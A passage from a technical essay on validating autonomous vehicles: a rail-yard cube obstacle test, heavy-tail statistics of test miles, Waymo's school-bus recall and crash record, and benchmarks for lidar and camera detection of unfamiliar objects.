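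Closed sites probably still produce fewer kinds of surprise, because so many things cannot get in. The incidents that still happen there suggest that operators should look for other surprises in map changes, recovery work after breakdowns, and informal shortcuts by staff.

### Rail yards and the cube test

Unlike vehicles in a mine, a train can only go where the track leads, which simplifies planning but prevents it from steering around anything. In May 2024 a driverless Rio Tinto train in Western Australia ran into stationary wagons loaded with iron ore, and the collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, according to Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. Nobody was hurt. A loaded ore train may need a kilometre or more to stop, so the railway's operator needs to know that the line ahead is clear.

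A shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a yard, is slow enough to rely on its own sensors. Developers would ordinarily test it with a list of likely obstacles, such as people, animals and dropped cargo, but no such list can be complete. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) instead use a cube as a generic test obstacle. They argue that machine-learning software for classifying obstacles is not yet ready for licensing, so the locomotive's decision should depend on whether something is on its track, not on what it is.

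They first tested a very small ODD: a simulated locomotive travelling from one particular track to another in a copy of the Munich North yard, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four parts with increasingly complicated track layouts, and placed cubes on the locomotive's track or beside it. The cubes had edges from 0.5 to 3 metres, in steps of half a metre. The smallest matched existing proposals for the smallest object a train must recognise, and the largest was roughly the size of a freight wagon. Each of eight layouts had one run for each cube size and one without a cube, making 56 runs in total.

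The software under test groups nearby lidar points into clusters and ignores any cluster with too few points. It then projects the space the locomotive will pass through onto a digital map of the track. If a cluster overlaps that space, the locomotive brakes. To pass the test, the locomotive had to stop safely before a cube on its own track and continue past one on a neighbouring track. Schäfer and Cichon judged the locomotive's behaviour and set no required detection distance, so the software could detect a cube late and still pass if the locomotive stopped in time.

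The software reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, detected those of about 2 metres only intermittently, and missed larger ones. Schäfer and Cichon attribute this to the default settings of the clustering algorithm. They do not name the setting responsible, but such algorithms often reject clusters with too many points, and a large cube close to the sensor would produce many points. The locomotive could therefore stop for an object the size of a dog but hit one the size of a wagon. Testers would have found this fault if they had included a wagon, but not if they had listed only people, animals and debris.

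The locomotive also braked for cubes that were not in its way, because its map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points. If these were evenly spaced, they would be about 58 metres apart. A straight line between two points on a curve departs from the real track by at most about

s = L²/8R

where L is the distance between the points and R is the radius of the curve. For a curve with a radius of 200 metres, chosen here for illustration, the error is about 2.1 metres. That is enough to make an object beside the track appear to be on it. Another fault appeared when there was no cube at all: the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had written the function to stop it there.

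The test showed all this cheaply, but cubes differ from real obstacles in several ways. A person lying across the rails is less than half a metre high, and a hanging cable has almost no volume. The cubes also stood still, so the runs did not show whether the software would brake for a worker about to step onto the track. A simulated cube has flat, solid faces, whereas a real obstacle may be full of gaps or reflect little laser light. Passing with every size of cube would be good evidence that the software can detect solid, stationary objects of those sizes in that yard and that weather.

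Schäfer and Cichon suggest that the method could also be useful for road vehicles. It would suit a mine or a slow shuttle fairly well, because those vehicles can also stop for something harmless without much trouble. It would be much harder to use on a freeway. In one part of the rail test, the cube stood 10 metres from the locomotive, where its half-metre edge spans almost 3 degrees. A loaded truck at 65 mph would have to detect the same cube from at least 155 metres away, where the edge spans less than 0.2 degrees. The truck would also need to distinguish the cube from an empty cardboard box of the same size.

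## Can enough test miles find all the surprises?

A developer who cannot list every surprise in advance can still test vehicles on the road, fix each failure and keep driving. Koopman called this process "drive/fail/fix" in the 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* and warned that it might never make a vehicle acceptably safe. The outcome depends mostly on how rare each kind of surprise is. In a billion test miles, a developer would find nearly all of a hundred fairly rare kinds, but only about 1% of a hundred thousand extremely rare ones.

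Those two results come from Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. The slides leave out the arithmetic, but it is short. Suppose there are N kinds of surprise, and a vehicle meets each kind once every m miles on average. All the kinds together then produce one surprise every m/N miles. The chance of driving one mile without meeting a particular kind is 1 − 1/m. The chance of driving T miles without meeting it is that number multiplied by itself T times, which is very close to exp(−T/m) when m is large. On average, T test miles therefore reveal this share of the kinds:

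share found = 1 − exp(−T/m)

If the developers fix every kind they find, the remaining kinds produce one surprise every

(m/N) × exp(T/m) miles.

N does not appear in the first formula. The share found depends only on how long the test is compared with m.

### Two fleets, a billion miles each

Koopman's first example has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and his second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In both examples, a fleet starts with one surprise every million miles, so nobody could tell the two apart by their initial rate of surprises.

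After a billion miles, the first fleet has encountered each kind about ten times. The chance that it has missed a given kind is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that it has missed at least one of the hundred is about 0.5%, so the developers have probably seen them all.

The second fleet has also met about a thousand surprises, but nearly every one was of a different kind. It has encountered about 1% of all the kinds (1 − exp(−0.01)). If the developers make the thousand or so repairs needed to fix those, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

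Driving more test miles would hardly be practical. Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. To make the second fleet's surprises ten times rarer, exp(T/m) has to equal 10, which takes 230 billion miles. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and reported a total of over 270 million by the end of June. At that rate, about 50 million miles a quarter, 230 billion miles would take more than a thousand years.

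Real roads presumably have both common and rare kinds of surprises. Suppose each kind accounts for half of the surprises a fleet meets. A billion miles of testing removes almost all the common ones, so surprises become half as frequent and the programme looks like a success. Halving them again takes about 70 billion miles. Koopman calls this levelling-off a ceiling. A developer who extrapolated from the early progress would badly underestimate the testing still needed.

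### Adding a highway limit

Suppose the second fleet's developers limit it to highways, and that this removes 90% of both the common and the rare kinds of surprise. The 90% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. The table compares the three fleets.

| Fleet | Kinds of surprise | Miles per surprise before testing | Kinds found in a billion miles | Miles per surprise after repairs |
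|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few kinds | 100 | 1 million | Nearly all | About 22 billion |
| Many kinds | 100,000 | 1 million | 1% | 1.01 million |
| Many kinds, highways only | 10,000 | 10 million | 1% | 10.1 million |

Limiting the fleet to highways immediately makes surprises ten times rarer, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 230 billion miles of testing. This is a strong argument for the limit. But developers still find only 1% of the remaining kinds of surprise during the test, because each kind is as rare as before.

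One assumption in the example favors the highway limit, namely that each remaining kind of surprise turns up as often per highway mile as it did per mile of mixed driving. Some kinds, such as mattresses that fall off vehicles at speed, probably happen mainly on highways, so a highway-only fleet would meet them more often per mile. If every remaining kind turned up four times as often, the highway fleet would at first meet a surprise every 2.5 million miles, and testing would find about 4% of the kinds.

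Other kinds of surprises may become harder to find on freeways. EVMagz reports that Pierre Kreitmann of Waymo considered freeways difficult partly because critical events happen less often there, so the system gets less exposure to them. Waymo used simulation and closed courses to make up for this. Koopman objects that both methods test only what somebody has already thought of. They are still useful for varying a known event. Engineers who have seen one ladder on a freeway can simulate a thousand, at different angles and in different light, but this would not reveal an object they had not thought of, such as a chicken coop.

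### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A developer doesn't know N or m, but its own records contain a clue to which fleet it has. In the first fleet nearly every surprise has happened before, while in the second almost none has. I. J. Good published a way to use this clue in 1953, now called Good–Turing estimation. If a log contains n surprises, and f₁ of them belong to kinds that appear only once, then

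chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

To see why, we can remove one surprise from the log at random, treat it as the next one on the road, and check whether the rest of the log contains another of its kind. There will be no other exactly when the removed surprise was the only one of its kind, which happens with probability f₁/n.

If a developer has logged 500 surprises and 300 of them are the only examples of their kind, about 60% of future surprises will be of a new kind. The estimate would be close to zero for Koopman's first fleet and about 99% for his second. A log like this could settle much of the argument about test miles, at least for one company's vehicles on the roads they have already driven.

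Developers need to keep logging encounters with each kind of surprise after they fix the mistake it caused. If they log only mistakes and fix each kind after its first appearance, every kind they fix successfully will look like a one-off. They should also count seven cars misreading the same set of cones as one observation, because the repeats give little evidence about whether the next surprise will be new.

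The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended Good–Turing estimation to situations that a system has seen too seldom, as well as those it has never seen. Their measure is the total probability of all situations that appear fewer than τ times in the data:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every situation x seen fewer than τ times

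The researchers tested the measure on wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on driving. One set of sensor data had 1,533 five-second recordings from two people. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity, such as walking, 44 when also sorted by the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when then sorted by the intensity of the movement as well. The measure rose each time, although the data had not changed.

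Pal and colleagues' main result is that situations seen fewer than five times account for about 95% of the probability in both a finely divided set of sensor data and the hospital records. This is weaker evidence of a heavy tail than it sounds. The hospital data covers only 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and few codes could appear five times in a sample that small. Pal and colleagues also calculated the published figures from plain frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero, instead of using the Good–Turing formula. The 95% therefore describes situations that appeared one to four times and leaves out the unseen ones.

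Their point about definitions does carry over to driving. An analyst who treats every solid object in a lane as one kind will find almost nothing new in a year of freeway data, while one who separates sofas from mattresses, and wet roads from dry ones, will find something new nearly every time. Neither is wrong, but the useful definition depends on the software. Two surprises are the same kind if one repair fixes both, and developers often learn whether it does only after making it.

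### What a clean record rules out

Even if test miles cannot find every surprise, they can show how often surprises happen. The simplest case is a fleet that has had none. If events occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is exp(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, driving n miles without an event rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/n events per mile. Aurora's trucks had driven roughly 250,000 miles without a human driver by January 2026. A clean record of that length would rule out rates above about one event per 83,000 miles. A truck that got into serious trouble once every 100,000 miles on average would still have about an 8% chance of driving that far without any.

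Deaths are much rarer, so testing for them takes many more miles. To show with the same confidence that a fleet causes fewer deaths than the Interstate average of 0.57 per 100 million vehicle miles, a company would need to drive about 526 million miles without a death.

Koopman advises testing for three to ten times the interval between mishaps that a developer hopes to demonstrate. The lower figure comes from the rule of three, which applies only if no mishaps occur during testing. A fleet that averages one critical mishap per 100 million miles will have about ten in a billion miles. A developer could claim with 95% confidence that its fleet's rate is lower than that only if the fleet had no more than four critical mishaps in the billion miles.

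Measuring the rate of surprises is much easier than finding every cause. Koopman's second fleet would meet about a thousand surprises in a billion miles, enough to estimate its rate to within about 6%. But the developers could hardly reduce that rate by fixing one kind of surprise at a time.

### How much does one repair fix?

The pessimistic case assumes that the tail is heavy. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides, and in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* he still says only that the distribution "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. He gives no count, but he argues that the world contains, for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases, because ordinary things combine in so many ways.

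But one repair can fix many situations, so an infinite number of situations may need only a finite number of repairs. Suppose the second fleet's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member of a family fixes them all. The fleet would then meet each family once per billion miles on average. In a billion miles of testing, it would find 63% of the families, and fixing those would increase the average distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. If each family had 1,000 members instead, there would be only 100 families, each met once per 100 million miles, the same numbers as for the first fleet.

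Much depends on how well software fixes generalise. Software that reliably stopped for any large solid object would handle sofas, cattle troughs and golf carts, including objects no test vehicle had encountered. A rule for police traffic breaks would cover far fewer situations. Koopman expects artificially generated training data to help with some new combinations of familiar things, but bets that it will not be enough.

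He also says that the goal was always to catch enough edge cases that people are willing to live with the remaining risk, not to catch them all. He thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if it can be reached at all. His forecast is a judgement based on recent robotaxi incidents, and we can't test it with the formulas above without real values for m and N.

### The school-bus recall

The calculations so far also assume that repairs work and that nothing else about the vehicle changes. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how both assumptions can fail. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymos began driving on too early after stopping for the buses.

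In its report to NHTSA for recall 25E084, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Earlier software had features to keep the cars from blocking buses, and those had not caused this problem. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the school bus's way and moved the car on. A billion test miles with the previous release would not have revealed this fault, because the update created it.

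Waymo installed a repair on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In a letter published by NHTSA, the Austin school district complained that five violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. But in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations since the update.

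At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the same bus. The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and it has added another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Engineers therefore had at least two problems to solve, because a change to the planning software could not have corrected the remote assistant's answer.

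In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency acted because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The repair may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the repair was much longer and the fleet was growing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The number of buses the cars met before and after the repair would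 show whether it worked, but Waymo has published only that its cars meet thousands a week.

Koopman sees the episode as a sign that retraining may not remove a bad behavior. He cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train the cars, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes such behaviors harder to correct. The recall report gives some support to a simpler explanation, at least for the original fault, which is that two individually sensible features worked badly together.

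### Failed repairs and new surprises

Failed repairs matter much less when surprises repeat. If each repair has an even chance of working, T/m in the second formula shrinks by half. Koopman's first fleet would then end up with one surprise every 148 million miles instead of every 22 billion. That is still much better than one every million, because each kind of surprise keeps coming back and the engineers can try again. School buses are on the road every school day, and freeway construction zones also came up often enough to show that Waymo's June repair was insufficient. In the second fleet, a failed repair would typically go unnoticed for another 100 billion miles.

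New kinds of surprise also keep arriving, through software updates, new vehicles, changed road layouts and expansion into new cities. Suppose one new kind appears for every A miles the fleet drives, and the developers successfully fix each kind as soon as a vehicle meets it. The number of unfixed kinds eventually settles at the point where the fleet finds them as fast as they appear:

N/m = 1/A

The left side is the rate of surprises per mile. In the long run, the fleet has one surprise every A miles, and the rarity of each kind affects only how long it takes to reach that rate. After that, further testing only keeps pace with new kinds of surprises and does not lower the rate. A company could lower it by introducing fewer new kinds, for instance by releasing fewer updates or staying on the same roads. Limiting vehicles to highways also lowers it if highways change less than cities do.

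### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash statistics are the best evidence against a pessimistic conclusion. In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer crashes), including 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

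Waymo made this comparison itself, but it is better than most corporate safety claims. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, using reports that federal rules require it to file, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. It adjusts the human crash rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That correction is uncertain and favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 73%, compared with 82%.

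Other data are consistent with this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with the reductions Waymo found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but it does not use mileage, so it cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall.

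### How a good average can leave the tail untested

Waymo's average crash rate already includes some rare surprises. If its cars met one surprise every million miles, they would have met about 270 by June 2026, and any resulting injuries would be in the statistics. If one surprise in ten injured somebody, surprises would cause 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. In the data to March 2026, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. Its fleet could therefore have as many undiscovered kinds of surprise as Koopman's second fleet and still be far safer on average than human drivers.

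Waymo's record is good evidence that surprises on the streets it has driven have not yet done much harm compared with human driving. Most human crashes have familiar causes, such as alcohol, speed and inattention, so a machine that avoids those can have quite a few strange failures before it does worse than people.

The average is much less informative about very rare disasters. A failure might happen only once per billion miles but kill ten people, perhaps when a vehicle hits a crowd or causes a pile-up. That failure alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the 1.19 for all American roads and almost double the Interstate rate. A fleet would still have a 76% chance of driving 270 million miles without the failure happening once. Waymo says it has too few miles to test whether its rate of fatal crashes differs from that of human drivers.

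Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. The school-bus violations covered by the recall caused no collisions, and Waymo's cars caused none when they entered freeway closures in 2026, so these figures include neither problem. The statistics also combine many software releases. This makes the average more precise, but a fault in the newest release could do a lot of harm before it noticeably changed a total built up over years. Waymo does not present the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough. It judges that separately for each release, before deployment.

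Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, which is its largest gap for a vehicle limited to highways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to report freeways separately when it has enough. The comparison doesn't include a freeway crash rate or the number of freeway miles driven.

The city results would not carry over directly to freeways. In the data to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 340. That difference accounts for nearly half of all the injury crashes avoided, and freeways have no intersections. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 73 against an expected 139, including crashes in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Sideswipes and similar crashes fell by 81% and single-vehicle crashes by 97%. These reductions are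 more encouraging because both types of crash happen on freeways, but the cars were driving at city speeds.

Human drivers are also harder to match on freeways. Waymo's research on 50 large urban areas found that their fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. A freeway fleet therefore has to be safer per mile than a city fleet to match human drivers, and it needs more miles to prove that it does. Waymo is not adding those driverless miles during its freeway pause.

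## Why do learned detectors miss unfamiliar objects, and how well do current methods find them?

Researchers have not yet shown that any method reliably finds every solid object in a lane at freeway distances. Most detectors choose from a fixed list of categories, and good ways of spotting objects outside that list are recent. On one leading benchmark, the best lidar methods of 2026 still miss about a third of the unfamiliar objects within 50 metres, and they produce far too many false alarms for automatic braking.

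### Choosing from a list

To train a closed-set detector, people draw boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects on a fixed list in thousands of recorded scenes. The detector proposes many candidate boxes for each scene. Training raises the "vehicle" score of a candidate that matches a labelled vehicle, and the "background" score of any candidate that matches no labelled object. If one of those scenes contains an unlabelled mattress at the roadside, training makes the detector more likely to classify mattresses as background.

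When the detector runs, it computes a raw score z for each entry on its list. Many detectors then convert the raw scores to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, with no share reserved for "none of these". Suppose a car gets raw scores of 8 for vehicle, 1 for background and 0 for person. The formula gives vehicle a probability of 99.9%. A mattress might get 3, 1 and 0. The evidence for a vehicle is much weaker, but the formula depends only on the differences between scores, so vehicle still gets a probability of 84%. If the mattress's highest score had been for background, the detector would have sent the planner no box.

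A model may misclassify an object it was not trained on or ignore it entirely (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*). Both errors have occurred with chairs. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows a lidar network that confidently labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle", and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network that labelled an armchair "road". The second mistake is worse, because a planner will normally avoid a vehicle but will drive straight over anything labelled road. Nekrasov and colleagues think the high confidence comes partly from context, since unfamiliar objects often appear in familiar surroundings.

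### A mattress at 85 metres

A car at 65 mph needs about 85 metres to stop. Suppose a mattress 1.5 metres wide and 25 centimetres thick is lying flat in its lane at that distance. In the image from a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, the mattress is a pale strip 67 pixels wide and 11 pixels high. A person studying the image would notice it, but a detector has to score it against the classes it was trained to recognise. The strip looks at least as much like a patch of concrete or a painted line as like a vehicle, so "background" may well get the highest score.

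The lidar collects less information about the mattress. If it has 128 beams spread evenly over 45 degrees, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart at 85 metres, so a beam hits the front of the mattress only about half the time. When one does, a lidar that takes 2,048 measurements per turn records about six points, all at the same height. A car at that distance would produce around twenty points at three heights. The lidar detector has learned the typical shapes of cars and people, and a single row of six points doesn't match either.

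Combining the camera and lidar may not be enough to detect the mattress. If the software merges boxes from two separate detectors, it has nothing to merge when both miss the mattress. If it requires both detectors to agree, it discards the mattress when only one finds it. Newer designs combine the camera and lidar signals before drawing any boxes, so weak evidence from each can add up. But developers usually train the combined network on the same list of object classes, which rewards it for distinguishing cars from people but not mattresses from road.

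*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding cameras to a lidar network. On ordinary scenes, the cameras raised the network's score for known categories from 35% to 48%. On scenes with unknown objects, the network with cameras was worse than the lidar-only version at separating unknown objects from known ones under all five scoring methods tested. Adding cameras to a second network gave mixed results. A network trained to recognise known objects may learn to use the extra sensor information only for that purpose.

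Both sensors can therefore record the mattress without it appearing on the planner's list. The free-space map might still mark that spot as blocked, unless the developers have filtered out clusters as small as six points.

### Measuring success

Many of the proposed remedies give every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, which is higher the less the point resembles the training data. Software then flags all points above some threshold. Recall is the share of truly unfamiliar points that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged points that are truly unfamiliar. Lowering the threshold increases recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision, or AP, summarises the trade-off:

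AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Here Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth step as the threshold falls. An AP of 100% means that every unfamiliar point scores higher than every ordinary one. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of ordinary points that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

These measures can be hard to interpret when unfamiliar objects are rare. Nekrasov and colleagues released a lidar benchmark called Spotting the Unexpected (STU) in 2025. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) report in *ReinSeg* that its validation scans contain about 194 million scored points, of which only 87,499 belong to unfamiliar objects. That is one point in about 2,200, so a random score would have an AP of 0.045%. An early 2026 method called LIDO had an FPR95 of about 35%, which means flagging 67.5 million ordinary points, or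 about 34,000 in an average scan to catch 42 unfamiliar points. Zhang and colleagues added eight cameras to LIDO and limited how much the images could alter the lidar signal. This reduced the number of false points to 20.6 million, which is still more than 10,000 per scan.

The STU recordings come from a vehicle with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Unfamiliar objects appear in 70 sequences. In two of these, the objects were already on public roads, including a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, the team placed objects such as chairs, surfboards and a computer monitor on quiet roads while spotters watched for traffic. They checked that none of these objects appeared in the training data. Researchers can test their methods on 19 validation sequences, and the organisers keep the labels of the other 51 hidden.

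### Anomaly scores and how they improved

The simplest anomaly scores use the raw numbers that the probability formula discards. In the example above, the car's highest raw score was 8 and the mattress's was 3, so a low maximum would mark the mattress as unfamiliar. A related score, energy, combines all the raw scores as log Σ exp(zⱼ), which comes to 8.0 for the car and 3.2 for the mattress. Developers can add either score to a trained network without retraining it.

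Networks often give unfamiliar objects high raw scores too. On STU's hidden test set, the maximum-score method had an AP of 0.95%. The best of the original baselines, which measured disagreement between three trained networks, had an AP of only 5.2% and an FPR95 of 58%.

Most of the later progress came from training networks on examples of the unfamiliar. One source is objects in existing driving datasets that fit none of the listed categories, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. Li and colleagues found that training on these alone gave an AP of 2.1% on the validation set, apparently because the network memorised a few kinds of object. Training only on artificial bumps, made by raising patches of the recorded road surface by smoothly varying random amounts, gave 67%, and adding the uncategorised objects as uncertain examples gave 74%. The bumps may work because they don't look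 like any particular object, so the network has to learn what separates ordinary road from anything sticking out of it.

The resulting method, NDP, also recognised known objects almost as well as the original network did. Training the network to treat the leftovers as an extra category had roughly halved its score for known objects.

*Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds reconstruction errors as evidence of anomalies. Part of its system, RGDB, learns to rebuild the network's internal description of ordinary scenes from a few stored patterns. This part rebuilds road and parked cars accurately but should make larger or more unusual errors on a mattress, and RGDB uses those errors as the anomaly score. Another part learns from artificial anomalies, much as NDP does. RGDB also uses up to four earlier scans, because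 random errors in single scans tend to average out when scans are combined.

The table gives results on the STU validation set, with NDP's hidden-test result for comparison. REL is an energy-based method from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), and COVAL is the method that scored closest to RGDB in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. An object counts as found if its predicted and true outlines overlap by more than half.

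| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks (2025 baseline) | 6.9% | 37.3% | 18% |
| REL | 10.7% | 9.6% | 49% |
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% | 32% |
| NDP | 74.2% | 1.4% | 51% |
| COVAL | 89.0% | 0.13% | 68% |
| RGDB | 90.0% | 0.08% | 66% |
| NDP, hidden test set | 61.3% | 3.3% | 26% |

AP rose from 7% to 90% in about eighteen months, but RGDB still missed about a third of the objects. It found 1,531 of about 2,330, counting each object once per scan (last column). AP can be high despite these misses because it counts points, and nearby objects have most of them. The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance. A chair at 10 metres therefore contributes about 25 times as many points as the same chair at 50 metres, so a method can miss many distant chairs without losing much AP.

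The overlap rule makes the object column a somewhat strict measure, since a car could brake for a chair even if its software had outlined only the backrest. But some objects were missed entirely. Jiang and colleagues trained the two parts of their system separately and set each to flag 0.1% of ordinary points. Each part found objects that the other missed, but neither flagged a single point on 429 objects, again counted once per scan.

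NDP found about half as many objects on the hidden test set as on the validation set, where researchers can see how design choices affect the score. Jiang and colleagues report only validation results, so RGDB and COVAL may also do worse on roads their developers have not studied.

Another problem for highways is that the benchmark's scores describe detection at city distances. Its labels extend to 150 metres, but the standard evaluation stops at 50 because one of the main training datasets has no labels beyond that. The evaluation also ignores objects with fewer than five points. On the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 65 mph that detects a mattress at 50 metres will hit it at about 46 mph. The team drove no faster than 50 km/h when recording the staged scenes, and at that speed 50 metres is plenty of room to stop.

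An anomaly score may be too low for an unfamiliar object that resembles ordinary scenery, or too high for an ordinary thing that looks odd. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses in their own method. LIDO's scores rose at long range, near boundaries such as the edge of a sidewalk, and in categories with few training examples, according to *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026). For a vehicle trained mostly on freeways, those rare categories might include pedestrians.

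### Camera benchmarks, night and snow

Researchers worked on the same problem with cameras for years before STU. Lost and Found (2016) contains stereo images of small objects that its makers placed on five streets. Fishyscapes (2019) reused some of those images and also pasted foreign objects into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one track of unusual pictures from the web and another of staged obstacles. CODA (2022) selected rare objects from existing driving datasets, some of which include lidar. Nekrasov and colleagues object that CODA's cones and barriers may also appear in the training data, in which case they aren't unfamiliar.

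Recent methods leave little room for improvement on SegmentMeIfYouCan. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on its obstacle track, and *LARAD* (2026) reports 96.6% on its track of web pictures. Scores on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes vary more, even for a single method. *LARAD* lists PixOOD at 93.6%, while *SAFe* lists it at 40.6% before applying its own refinements. Differences in test images or training might explain the gap, but it shows that comparing scores from different papers is risky.

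SAFe also shows that a method can score highly on camera images and still be far from a usable detector. It runs each image through large general-purpose vision networks and estimates how probable their output would be in an ordinary street scene. Its AP for picking out each unfamiliar object separately is between 18% and 42%, depending on the dataset. It also takes 7.7 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel 224 metres.

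STU covers only clear daytime weather. DriveOSS, which Yan and colleagues released in October 2026, adds night, cloud, rain and snow. It has 33 sequences with unknown objects, including ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. When LIDO was set to detect 95% of the unfamiliar points in DriveOSS, it also flagged 33% of the ordinary ones (its FPR95). That was about the same as on STU, but its average precision (AP) was only 4.4%. The method with the highest AP, 12.6%, could detect 95% of the unfamiliar points only by flagging every ordinary point too.

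The DriveOSS tests did not include NDP, COVAL or RGDB, so it is unclear how much of the recent progress would carry over to snowy nights. Bad weather and new places may be only part of the difficulty, but they also made familiar objects harder to recognise. LIDO's score for known categories fell from 58% on ordinary scenes to 41% on the scenes with unknown objects. A network that has trouble recognising a car in snow will probably give some cars high anomaly scores.

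### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Other methods detect obstacles without classifying them. One estimates the road surface from lidar points, removes the points that belong to it, and treats any remaining cluster as an obstacle. Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into a 3D grid and estimate whether each cell is filled. Either method could mark the mattress's part of the lane as blocked without identifying the mattress, much as the rail-yard locomotive in the cube test braked for any cluster of points on its track.

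The difficulty at freeway range is locating the road surface accurately. If the software misjudges the road's slope by a tenth of a degree, its estimate of the surface height is off by 15 centimetres at 85 metres. It could then mistake a pallet 15 centimetres high for road, or bare road for a pallet. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. Software that only detects objects rising above the road will also miss a flooded lane or a washed-out bridge.

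Occupancy networks don't rely on a single fixed threshold to separate road from obstacle, but they are usually trained on data too. If the training scans contain almost no mattresses, a network may well learn to treat a few raised points on a freeway as noise.

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, kept the boxes but replaced the categories with just two labels, harmful and harmless. An object is harmful if it overlaps a danger zone ahead of the car, which turns with the steering and lengthens with speed:

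zone length = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance

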